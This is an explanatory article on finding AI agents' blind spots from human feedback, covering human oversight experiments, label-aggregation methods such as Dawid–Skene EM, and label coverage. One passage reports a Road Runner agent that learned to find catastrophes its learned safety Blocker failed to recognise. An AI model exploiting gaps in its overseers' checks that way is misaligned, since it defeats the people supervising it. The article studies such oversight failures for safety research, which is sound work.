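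Their Generative Error Model describes how an actor arrives at an action. Some features are hidden from the actor, which fills the gaps with an assumption, for instance that every object is green. It then takes the best action for the world it assumes, except that with probability η it acts at random. Write b for the set of hidden features, oᵢ for what the actor perceives in case i, s for the world it assumes, aᵢ for its action and D for all the recorded cases. Bayes' rule then gives

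$$P(b,\eta\mid D)\ \propto\ P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i\sum_s P(s\mid o_i)\,\pi^*(a_i\mid s,\eta),$$

where π* is the best policy with the random actions mixed in, and oᵢ depends on b. A hidden feature explains errors that recur in the same circumstances, while noise explains errors that turn up anywhere.

The first test used a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. It acted at random 10 per cent of the time. After 100 recorded actions, the model assigned a 70 per cent probability to the correct answer, that only colour was hidden, but it overestimated the noise at 40 per cent. Allowing for noise still helped. When the agent acted at random 30 per cent of the time, a version with the noise fixed at 1 per cent attributed the random actions to additional blind spots.

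In the second test, real people studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a short refresher after every five. The researchers had made the salt and the sugar indistinguishable. Of the 2,420 recorded actions, about 24 per cent were errors: 7 per cent involved salt or sugar, and 17 per cent had other causes. The model identified exactly the right pair of hidden ingredients in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for a random guess. It did about as well as a version given a roughly correct noise level.

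The task was meant to be hard, so the 24 per cent is not an estimate of how often a supervisor would mislabel an agent's actions. The mix of errors is more informative, because nearly a third of the mistakes came from something the participants could not perceive, and averaging over more of their actions would not have removed those mistakes. The model could in principle find a supervisor's blind spots in the same way, but only if somebody else knew the right answers. Even then, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, a blind spot with little carelessness and a lot of carelessness with no blind spot may fit noisy data equally well.

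### Two overseers and three Atari games

Human labels can take hours of work, and even a few mistakes in them can matter, as an early experiment shows. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a game without ever causing a "catastrophe", which they defined separately for each game. In Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent and blocked catastrophic actions for about four and a half hours. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned from their decisions and took over.

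In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. Road Runner was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the level, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the Blocker did not recognise. After 16 million frames, it found one by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen.

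Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. The overseers had helped design the experiment and knew what they were looking for, but their labels still contained mistakes worth correcting. They found some of these by checking frames where the trained Blocker's output differed from the label. This is much faster than checking every label again, but it misses any mistake that the Blocker has learned to repeat.

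They estimate the labour by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed for training. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

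False alarms also matter more when catastrophes are rare. If the overseers had wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the safe actions, the Pong data would have contained about 200 false alarms alongside the 120 real catastrophes. At one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, the same error rate would have produced about 120,000 false alarms alongside the same 120 catastrophes. Supervisors face the same problem when an agent's blind spots are rare.

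### Which action a late correction refers to

Saunders and colleagues avoided most delay problems by slowing the games down and blocking each action before it took effect. They also chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Supervisors cannot slow down real traffic. If a driving agent makes ten decisions a second and the supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to react, the correction arrives eight states late. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected such delays with real people and left matching corrections to earlier actions for later research.

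When a correction arrives late, the agent must work out which of its recent actions was wrong. This credit assignment problem has long been a concern in learning from human feedback. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) cite TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), a system that learns to predict a person's numerical feedback, as evidence that corrections can lag behind an agent's behaviour.

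When a correction may be late, a simple response is to spread the blame over several recent states. The correction then shows that something went wrong in that window, but not which state is a blind spot. Multiple-instance learning deals with this kind of problem, where a label applies to a group of examples rather than to each one. Repeated corrections can help identify the state to blame, because it should appear in many of the windows, while harmless states should also appear often in stretches without a correction.

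Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied unprompted delays by human experts supervising a simulated car. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. The experts later graded each delay on a four-point scale, from stepping in after a minor mistake to failing to prevent the crash.

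The researchers use these grades to compare stretches of driving. If one supervisor stepped in during a stretch, and an equally strict or stricter supervisor let another stretch pass, the first stretch must have been worse. Their method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons and from examples of the experts' own driving, and trains the car to avoid high-cost actions.

On a simulated highway, 34 per cent of the resulting drives ended in a crash or another disqualifying error, compared with 85 per cent for a standard method that imitates the experts' corrections. An earlier method, which treats the states just before an intervention as bad, failed on every drive. Zhu and colleagues also tried treating every state in the 30 steps before an intervention as bad, which worked poorly, probably because many of those states were harmless. Using the grades helped much less at a simulated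 intersection, where 40 per cent of drives failed, compared with 45 per cent for imitation.

A separate test, designed to isolate the effect of delay, used a simulated expert and a simulated humanoid body, which was too difficult for people to control. The data sets were all the same size. The standard imitation method earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

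### When real people step in

A simulated oracle, like the one in the blind-spot experiments, usually objects as soon as an action falls too far below the best one. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether real people do the same. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, and the researchers recorded about 200,000 steps. They trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to judge the robot's actions.

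People intervened when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. Its current action was about equally good, relative to the best available, whether or not they intervened. An unacceptable label from a real person may therefore reflect the last few seconds rather than the action it is attached to. The same agent state could be labeled acceptable when the robot has just arrived there and unacceptable when it has been stuck for a while, even if no feature is hidden from the robot.

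The participants' corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions, and often differed from what the robot finally learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this partly to tasks with several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Comparing the agent's actions with these corrections would therefore produce a lot of mismatch noise.

These findings cast some doubt on conclusions drawn from simulated oracles. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they did with real people, then ranked them again with different simulated supervisors. The ranking matched the human one exactly when the simulated supervisor responded to stalled progress, but less closely when it responded to individual bad actions. The evidence is limited, with six methods and few participants, but it suggests that a comparison of corrections with demonstrations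 could also give different results with real people than with simulated oracles.

The people in these studies also intervened often. *MILE* (2025) reports that people intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time in a user study with a real robot, and interventions made up about a fifth of the steps that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded. Somebody supervising an agent with rare blind spots might instead wait hours for a single error. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to become less attentive as an agent improves, so the share of missed errors could be highest when each error is most valuable as a label. They describe missed and late takeovers but do not count them. To measure the share of missed errors, a second person, preferably with different blind spots, would have to review recordings of the periods when the supervisor did not intervene.

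## Few labels, and states that nobody labels

Even an oracle who never misses an error can judge only the situations that come up while they are watching. The oracle avoids danger when demonstrating a task, and stops the agent before the worst can happen when correcting it. Both methods therefore give few labels for the situations where the agent's errors would do the most harm, and collecting more labels in the same way does little to change that.

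### How a label budget spreads over states

A label budget limits how many encounters the oracle judges, and those encounters can be spread across many agent states or concentrated on a few. In the earlier example, where the agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of its encounters with a blind spot, ten labels on each of 1,000 agent states (10,000 in all) exposed about 65 of the 100 blind spots.

Now suppose that 8,000 of the labels fall on 100 states along the agent's usual route. That is 80 labels per state, enough to reveal almost every blind spot among them. The other 900 states share the remaining 2,000 labels, about two each, which reveal only about a fifth of their blind spots. If blind spots are equally common on and off the route, the same 10,000 labels now reveal fewer than 30 of them in total.

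Each extra acceptable label on a state makes the next one less likely to reveal a blind spot. With the same numbers, the first label on a new state has a 1 per cent chance of revealing one. After ten acceptable labels, the next has a 0.37 per cent chance, and after 23 it has about 0.1 per cent. It still makes sense to concentrate some labels on frequently visited states, because an error in a state that the agent enters every day does more harm than one in a state it enters once a year. Ideally, the distribution of labels across states would match that of the agent's future visits.

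A learner can correct for uneven coverage by counting its visits to each state, but it can't correct for encounters that the oracle avoids because of something the agent can't perceive. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a label is missing depends on facts the learner never records.

### What the agent learns about bad fruit

In Catcher, the oracle moves towards good fruits and away from bad ones, while the agent moves towards all of them. The oracle's demonstrations therefore contain states close to good fruits and far from bad ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that when the agent later approaches a bad fruit, it has no demonstration data for states close to bad fruits.

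This gap does not show up in the agent's records. Good fruits also fall on the right half of the screen, and the oracle catches them. The agent records those encounters under the same states it will perceive when it is about to touch a bad fruit. The agent would also have moved under the good fruit, so these encounters are all labeled acceptable. A state with the paddle under a low fruit can therefore collect many acceptable labels, none of them from an encounter with a bad fruit.

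The formula for such runs assumes that the agent's action is unacceptable equally often during and after labelling. Here, the action is never unacceptable during labelling, so acceptable labels are no evidence of safety. The driving agent has the same problem if its human demonstrator always pulls over early for ambulances. Its data will contain many ordinary white vehicles close behind the car, but no ambulances.

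Corrections bring the agent closer to the danger than demonstrations do. The agent heads for the bad fruit until the oracle interrupts and specifies another action, then follows its own policy until the next interruption. In Flappy Bird, demonstrations show the bird flying low near copper pipes, whereas corrections let it climb slightly too high before the oracle steps in. But the oracle never labels states beyond the point where it interrupts, so when the agent later starts a game close to a bad fruit, it has no good model of the danger there.

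How close the agent gets to trouble depends on how strict the oracle is. A strict oracle replaces every action that is not the best one, so the paddle follows the path the oracle would have taken. Corrections then produce the same states and labels as demonstrations, except where several actions are equally good. A lenient oracle lets the agent get closer and interrupts only when the next action would be much worse than the best one, so its corrections contain more of the states where the agent gets into trouble.

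### Scores for the five types of feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a detector on each of the five types of feedback in Catcher and measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. "Seen" states are those the detector had labels for, and "unseen" states are the rest.

| Feedback type | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
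|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states with review | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states without review | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations without review | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between the two oracles, because the lenient oracle leaves fewer blind spots to find. The seen states also differ from row to row, so small differences mean little.

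The choice of states had a much larger effect than mismatch noise. Random states with review and demonstrations with review use the same labeling rule and differ only in where the labels come from. With a strict oracle, the score on seen states was 0.996 for random states and 0.476 for demonstrations. Leaving out the review hardly changed either score. The low scores for demonstrations on seen states suggest that missing states are only part of the problem. Some blind spots probably had labels, but only from harmless encounters.

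With a strict oracle, demonstrations and corrections scored almost the same, which is expected if the oracle keeps the agent on the oracle's own path. With a lenient oracle, corrections scored 0.636 on seen states, three times the score of demonstrations without review, so corrections would be the better choice in that case if both took the same effort to collect.

The near-perfect scores for random states show how well the method can work with good coverage in a small game, but they don't show what is practical. Asking for labels at random moments of a drive is feasible, but those moments still come from the route the driver or the agent chose, so the states are not random.

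### Why a review made the detector worse

With a lenient oracle, a review lowered the F1 score for demonstrations on seen states from 0.209 to 0.084, although it removes mismatch noise and would be expected to help. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is never smaller than the smaller of the two, so at least one of them must have been 8.4 per cent or lower after the review.

In Catcher, mismatches between the agent and an optimal oracle occur when a bad fruit is falling. If the fruit is still far away, a lenient oracle accepts the agent's move towards it, so a review changes the label from unacceptable to acceptable. The new label is correct, but the old one was among the few signs in the data of a problem on the right half of the screen.

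In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 demonstration labels are mismatches, and only five of those are real errors. Reviewing the mismatches reduces the share of unacceptable labels from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The method uses the labels to estimate how common blind spots are, then sets its threshold so that it flags about that many. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the shortage of unacceptable labels, which made the estimate inaccurate and left the classifier with little to learn from.

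The way the oracle judges actions also contributes. It accepts a move towards a distant bad fruit because Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent will act optimally afterwards and avoid it. But this agent keeps moving towards the fruit, so the oracle accepts each early step even though together they lead to a collision.

A false label at a distance can therefore be useful, because it makes the agent ask for help early, and the oracle then moves it away from the fruit. The label still counts as a mistake in the F1 score, since the distant state isn't a blind spot under the lenient oracle's definition, and it leads to extra queries. The benefit depends on the geometry of Catcher, where harmless mismatches lie on the way to harmful ones. There would be no such early warning for mismatches about whether to pass a cyclist or slow down.

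### Carrying unacceptable labels forward

The 2020 paper tests two remedies for the missing states. The first, for corrections, extends each "unacceptable" label to the states the agent would probably have reached without the interruption.

The agent first collects corrections in the usual way. From the same data, it estimates a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. For every unacceptable label, the system uses the model to predict the agent's path and also labels the states a few steps ahead as unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also suggest a version in which the label gets weaker with distance, so that it can be applied to states further ahead. They learn the model from real-world data because the simulator's dynamics may differ, but regard the simulator as a fallback when real-world data are scarce.

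To see how much the interruptions hurt the results, they also let the agent play the altered Catcher without interruption while the oracle silently labelled its actions. This would be unacceptable on a real road, but it gave the agent labels from beside the bad fruits, and the resulting detector helped it earn much more reward. Corrections with labels carried forward brought similar rewards without the dangerous data collection. Carrying labels forward also raised rewards in Flappy Bird, bringing them closer to those of an agent that always asks.

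Catcher is an easy case for a transition model because good and bad fruits fall at the same constant speed. The agent can predict the next few states well without knowing which kind is falling. But an ambulance may move differently from an ordinary white car, and a model that treats them as the same object will predict a blend of their movements. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect transition models to be harder to estimate when the state has many dimensions, and propose learning a simpler representation first.

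The main risk is applying the label to a safe state. If an ambulance overtakes the car two seconds after a correction, a label carried five seconds forward will be applied to an empty road. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept some of these errors because they make the agent more cautious, and consider the method worthwhile as long as the errors are few.

Even a few wrong predicted labels can matter when the system combines labels. Unlike a perfect oracle's unacceptable label, a predicted one doesn't prove that the state is unsafe. If the aggregation step treats both kinds alike and keeps the rule that safe states never receive unacceptable labels, one wrong prediction is enough to flag a safe state as unsafe, whatever its other labels. Suppose the system carries 100 corrections three steps forward, creating 300 new labels. If one in ten of these lands on a different safe state, the system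 would flag 30 safe states. Giving predicted labels a lower weight or a separate error rate would avoid this.

Spreading one verdict over many states can work well under the right conditions. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tests a filter that selects safe runs from recorded data. It applies each verdict on a thousand-step run to every state in the run, so 200 verdicts produce about 200,000 labelled states. With only about 2,000 of those states, the share of unsafe runs among the selected ones rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The researchers attribute the approach's strength to a few state features that clearly separate safe runs from unsafe ones. An agent with blind spots lacks such a feature by definition and has to rely on proxies, so it tolerates careless labels less well.

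### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The second remedy starts with demonstrations the agent already has and adds a limited session in which the oracle monitors the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fixed the number of demonstration labels at 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then added increasing numbers of corrections.

In Catcher, adding corrections raised the F1 score considerably on seen states and also improved it on unseen ones. Corrections contain no mismatch noise, which made the labels easier to combine, and they come from states that the oracle avoids when it acts alone. In both games, the agent also earned more reward than with demonstrations alone.

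In the Catcher reward test, the researchers also carried the unacceptable labels forward, so the gain there reflects both remedies together. The comparison was with demonstrations alone, so it doesn't measure how much they add for an agent that already has the corrections. Demonstrations may still be worth having when they cost nothing extra, for instance when a company already has years of recordings of its human drivers.

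The best order for collecting demonstrations and corrections may depend on the task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compared pairs of feedback types in simulated tasks where a robot had to learn to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. In a box-pushing task with a small feedback budget, penalties were lower when demonstrations came first. In the vase task, the robot did better when corrections came first.

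### Choosing what to ask

So far, the agent has received labels only for states on its own path or the oracle's. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Lakkaraju and colleagues did this for classifiers by grouping similar inputs and directing more queries to groups in which they had already found errors. An agent can't choose as freely, because it must reach a state before anyone can judge its action there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the agent would have to request whole trajectories and choose the one likely to be most informative about all the states along it.

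*COLLIE* (2026), a method that uses human judgements to guide an agent's discovery of new skills, chooses short segments of behaviour in a similar way. It gives each state s a score based on its distance from the k nearest labelled states s⁽ʲ⁾:

$$H(s)\approx\log\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert s-s^{(j)}\rVert\right).$$

The score of a segment is the sum over its states, and people label the highest-scoring segments first. This would help an agent whose labels all come from one route. It would not help with the bad fruit, because the agent cannot distinguish a bad fruit from a good one in the same position. The distance between them is zero for the agent, so a state with labels from good fruits already counts as covered.

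Another approach is to request help where the agent's actions are likely to differ most from an expert's. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a robot to do this and reports that the resulting demonstrations were at least as informative as those from continuous supervision. In Catcher, this rule could direct queries to the right half of the screen, but only if the agent had already seen some disagreement there and could perceive a feature linking those examples to other states.

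Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, choose both the states and the type of feedback. Their robot groups states by their features and starts with equal numbers of queries in each group. After each round, it compares the answers with what its model had predicted. For a group k, the average surprise is

$$IG(k)=\frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s\in\Omega_k}\sum_{l}\hat p_t(l\mid s)\,\log\frac{\hat p_t(l\mid s)}{\hat q_{t-1}(l\mid s)}.$$

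Here Ωₖ is the set of states queried in the group, and l is a severity label: no side effect, mild or severe. For each state, p̂ₜ is the share of actions with each label according to the feedback, and q̂ₜ₋₁ is the share the model had predicted. The value is zero if the two agree. Groups with higher values receive more queries in the next round, but every group receives at least one. The robot then picks a type of feedback based on how informative it has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer.

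Thirty people tested the method with a robot arm that had to deliver two objects without hitting obstacles. The average penalty for side effects was 3.83 with the full method, 11.55 when the robot chose states at random, and 10.50 when it always asked for demonstrations. An earlier method that chose only the type of feedback had a penalty of 5.00. Choosing states well therefore greatly reduced the penalty with real people, at least in a small grid workspace.

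The participants also rated the effort of each type of feedback on a seven-point scale. Demonstrations received the highest rating (2.62) and simple approvals the lowest (2.11). This was the only significant difference between any two types. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had expected demonstrations to be easier to obtain than corrections. That may be true when the person is already driving, but in this study a demonstration meant guiding the arm by hand from a position the robot had chosen.

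To work on blind spots, the method would have to measure surprise differently. The robot could perceive obstacles and whether they were fragile, so its model could learn to predict the answers to its queries. Some large white vehicles are ambulances and most are not, but the driving agent can't tell them apart, so the answers it receives will keep changing and its predictions would keep failing. The method could then keep asking about a state that a single unacceptable label had already shown to be a blind spot. An agent that trusts its oracle could stop asking about such states and use its remaining queries on states with only acceptable labels. It would still need some way to encounter the ambulances its demonstrators avoid.

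## Combining conflicting labels with the Dawid–Skene method

Combining conflicting labels by majority vote misses any blind spot where the agent usually acts acceptably. In an example from MIT CSAIL, the agent does well nine times in ten in the ambulance state, so a majority vote would mark the state as safe.

If a blind spot produces unacceptable labels in 40 per cent of encounters, collecting more labels makes a majority vote less likely to catch it. The chance is 17 per cent with ten labels and less than 2 per cent with 100.

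A better rule would compare how many "unacceptable" labels a state receives with how many a safe state usually receives. Nobody knows in advance which states are safe, so the Dawid–Skene method estimates the second number from the labels themselves.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure how often individual observers made errors in patient records when the true answers were unavailable. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which anaesthetists read standard forms for 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

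Dawid and Skene knew neither the true ratings nor each anaesthetist's error rates, so they estimated both together from the pattern of agreement. If they had known the true ratings, they could have counted each anaesthetist's errors, and if they had known the error rates, they could have inferred the true ratings by giving more weight to the reliable anaesthetists.

In their model, each observer has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of every possible label for every possible truth. Let z be the true category of an item, π_z the share of items in that category, and θ_j(ℓ | z) the probability that observer j gives label ℓ when the truth is z. If observer j gave the label ℓ_j, then

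$$P(z \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_z \prod_j \theta_j(\ell_j \mid z).$$

The formula multiplies the observers' probabilities together, which assumes that their errors are independent once the truth is fixed.

Separate matrices matter when observers differ, because the same label can be stronger evidence from one observer than from another. If a supervisor objects in 40 per cent of encounters with blind spots and 5 per cent of encounters with safe states, an objection multiplies the odds of a blind spot by eight. If a more nervous supervisor objects in 60 per cent and 30 per cent, an objection only doubles the odds.

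### One matrix for all the labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues simplify the model by pooling all the labels into one confusion matrix, as if a single observer had given them. Pullin and colleagues call this the homogeneous Dawid–Skene model. With two labels and two kinds of state, the matrix contains only two unknown probabilities:

| | Acceptable label | Unacceptable label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | 1 − p_S | p_S |
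| Blind spot | 1 − p_B | p_B |

Here p_S is the probability that an encounter with a safe state produces an "unacceptable" label, and p_B is the same probability for a blind spot. The blind-spot rate π is the third unknown. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the method because it has few parameters, copes with sparse data and has performed consistently across different problems.

In the hospital, the matrix described the anaesthetists' skill. Here, when the labels are corrections from a perfect oracle, p_B describes the traffic instead, and a value of 40 per cent means that the agent's action is wrong in 40 per cent of its encounters with a blind spot. When the labels come from demonstrations, both probabilities also include mismatch noise.

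Pooling discards information about where a label came from. That does no harm with one simulated oracle and one type of feedback. An agent with several human supervisors, or with both corrections and demonstrations, could use a separate confusion matrix for each source, provided that each gave enough labels. Pullin and colleagues describe a compromise, a hierarchical version in which each observer has a separate matrix, but the model estimates it partly from the error rates typical of all the observers. This would help with a supervisor who has given only a few labels.

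### What ten labels are worth

Once the three numbers are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a state is a blind spot. For agent state i, let nᵢ be its number of labels, kᵢ the number that are unacceptable, and wᵢ the probability that it is a blind spot. Then

$$w_i=\frac{\pi\,p_B^{k_i}(1-p_B)^{n_i-k_i}}{\pi\,p_B^{k_i}(1-p_B)^{n_i-k_i}+(1-\pi)\,p_S^{k_i}(1-p_S)^{n_i-k_i}}.$$

In an invented example, 1,000 agent states have ten labels each, and the blind-spot rate is 10 per cent. An encounter produces an "unacceptable" label 40 per cent of the time in a blind spot and 5 per cent of the time in a safe state. The table shows the expected number of blind spots and safe states by count of unacceptable labels.

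| Unacceptable labels out of 10 | Blind spots (of 100) | Safe states (of 900) | Probability of a blind spot | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 538.9 | 0.1% | Safe |
| 1 | 4.0 | 283.6 | 1.4% | Safe |
| 2 | 12.1 | 67.2 | 15% | Safe |
| 3 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 70% | Safe |
| 4 | 25.1 | 0.9 | 97% | Safe |
| 5 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 99.7% | Tie |
| 6 or more | 16.6 | 0.0 | Over 99.9% | Blind spot |

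Each unacceptable label multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 0.4/0.05, or 8, and each acceptable label multiplies them by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Replacing an acceptable label with an unacceptable one therefore multiplies the odds by almost 13. Two such replacements, from one unacceptable label to three, raise the probability from 1.4 to 70 per cent.

If the agent treats every state above 50 per cent as a blind spot, it finds 83 of the 100 blind spots and wrongly flags about ten safe states. Majority voting finds 17 and flags no safe states. A rule that flags any state with an unacceptable label finds 99 but also flags 361 safe ones.

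MIT CSAIL explains that the algorithm can treat a situation as a blind spot even if the agent acted acceptably 90 per cent of the time, but whether it does depends on the labels. With the demonstration labels in the example, one unacceptable label in ten leaves only a 1.4 per cent chance of a blind spot, because safe states often receive such a label too. If the labels were corrections from a perfect oracle, the same record would prove a blind spot.

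A random forest classifier later extends the labels to other states. For each state in its training data, it receives one verdict and a confidence in that verdict. A state with two unacceptable labels would enter as "safe" with a weight of about 0.85. This drops the 15 per cent chance that the state is a blind spot, even though 12 of the 79 states with this record are blind spots. Entering the state twice, as "safe" with a weight of 0.85 and as a blind spot with a weight of 0.15, would preserve that chance. Elkan and Noto do this with unlabelled examples.

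### Finding the three numbers

The agent has to estimate π, p_B and p_S before it can use the formula. It uses expectation maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating the error rates.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues start by averaging the labels on each state, so the initial guess for the probability of a blind spot is the share of labels that are unacceptable:

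$$w_i=\frac{k_i}{n_i}.$$

The M step treats these guesses as if they were correct and estimates the three numbers from them. With N labelled agent states,

$$\pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i,\qquad p_B=\frac{\sum_i w_i k_i}{\sum_i w_i n_i},\qquad p_S=\frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)k_i}{\sum_i (1-w_i)n_i}.$$

These are ordinary proportions, except that each state counts partly as a blind spot and partly as safe. For example, a state with w = 0.3 and ten labels contributes three labels to the estimate for blind spots and seven to the estimate for safe states.

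The E step then puts the new numbers into the formula for wᵢ from the previous example to get better guesses for every state. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

If the 1,000 states in the example have exactly the labels in the table, the estimates develop as follows.

| | Blind-spot rate (π) | Unacceptable labels in blind spots (p_B) | Unacceptable labels in safe states (p_S) |
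|---|---|---|---|
| After the first M step | 8.5% | 29% | 6.6% |
| After the second M step | 10.1% | 38% | 5.2% |
| True values | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The first estimates are poor because the initial averages give a typical blind spot a probability of only 40 per cent. But they separate the two groups enough for the next E step to improve the guesses, even though the algorithm has no true labels for the states.

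Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure" way to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed labels most probable. No round of EM makes the observed labels less probable, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, so the starting values can affect the result.

Pullin and colleagues also point out that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own results, and that such values are usually implausible. For an agent, a p_S of exactly zero would mean that no safe state can ever receive an unacceptable label. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by adding a prior, an initial belief about the error rates that the data can gradually override. Its default prior carries about as much weight as eight earlier ratings, 60 per cent of them correct.

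That default prior suits doctors' labels better than blind-spot labels. It reflects a belief that observers do better than a coin flip, but even a perfect oracle labels most actions "acceptable" in a blind spot where the agent rarely goes wrong. A developer would need a prior that allows p_B to be small and assumes only that it is larger than p_S.

### Fixing the error rate of safe states at zero

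For feedback without mismatch noise, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set p_S to zero, so EM has to estimate only π and p_B.

Under this constraint, any state with an unacceptable label is a blind spot with probability 1. For a state with only acceptable labels, the E step reduces to the earlier formula for a run of acceptable labels, with p_B in place of q. A simple search would find the states with unacceptable labels, so the algorithm is useful for estimating how likely the remaining states are to be blind spots and how common blind spots are overall.

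One needless human correction therefore marks a safe state as a blind spot, and running EM for longer does not help. Every state with an unacceptable label now counts fully as a blind spot. No unacceptable labels remain among the safe states, so the next M step estimates p_S as zero again, even if the developer has removed the constraint by then.

These slips also distort the estimates for all other states. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 states with ten labels each, the mismatch noise is replaced by a supervisor who wrongly objects in 1 per cent of encounters with safe states. About 86 of the 900 safe states then receive at least one unacceptable label. The constrained method has to treat these states as blind spots in which the agent seldom makes mistakes. Its best fit gives a blind-spot rate of about 20 per cent, twice the true value, and a p_B of about 25 per cent instead of 40.

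A small positive value for p_S is much safer. If p_S is 0.1 per cent and the other numbers are as before, one unacceptable label in ten gives a 31 per cent chance of a blind spot, and two give a 99.7 per cent chance. Developers could fix p_S at a value based on experience with the supervisor, or start with a prior and update it using the labels.

### How many labels each state needs

EM always returns three numbers, even if the labels contain too little information to determine them. The reason is clearest if every state has the same number of labels, n. The number of unacceptable labels on a randomly chosen state then follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

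$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\left[\pi\,p_B^{k}(1-p_B)^{n-k}+(1-\pi)\,p_S^{k}(1-p_S)^{n-k}\right].$$

A binomial distribution describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin. The mixture is like a bag of coins of two kinds, each with its own bias. Somebody draws a coin, tosses it n times, records the number of heads and puts it back. The task is to work out both biases, and the share of each kind in the bag, from a long list of these counts.

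A model is identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would reveal its parameters. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that all finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable. Mixtures of binomials are identifiable only with enough tosses, which here are the labels for each state. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives a counting argument. With n labels per state, there are n + 1 possible counts of unacceptable labels. Their shares must add up to 1, so the data supply only n independent numbers. Three unknowns therefore require at least three labels per state. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a proof that three labels are also enough for two groups, since a mixture of m groups is identifiable exactly when n is at least 2m − 1.

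Two labels per state are too few, as two imaginary worlds show. In World A, as in the earlier example, 10 per cent of states are blind spots. Blind spots receive unacceptable labels in 40 per cent of encounters, and safe states receive them in 5 per cent. In World B, about 39.6 per cent of states are blind spots, which receive unacceptable labels in about 21.5 per cent of encounters, and safe states never receive any. The table gives the expected number of states with each record, out of 1,000.

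| Record | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 unacceptable out of 2 | 848 | 848 |
| 1 out of 2 | 134 | 134 |
| 2 out of 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 0 unacceptable out of 3 | 793 | 796 |
| 1 out of 3 | 165 | 157 |
| 2 out of 3 | 35 | 43 |
| 3 out of 3 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

With two labels per state, the two worlds produce identical data, although one has four times as many blind spots as the other. No algorithm could tell them apart, however many states it examined. A third label makes only a small difference. With 1,000 states, chance alone could easily turn 35 into 43 or 6.5 into 3.9. Three labels per state is therefore the theoretical minimum, and a real agent would need more labels, more states or both.

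#### Fewer labels under the constraint

If p_S is known to be zero, only two unknowns remain and two labels per state are enough. Let f₁ be the share of states with exactly one unacceptable label out of two, and f₂ the share with two. Then f₁ = 2πp_B(1 − p_B) and f₂ = πp_B², which gives

$$p_B=\frac{2f_2}{f_1+2f_2},\qquad \pi=\frac{(f_1+2f_2)^2}{4f_2}.$$

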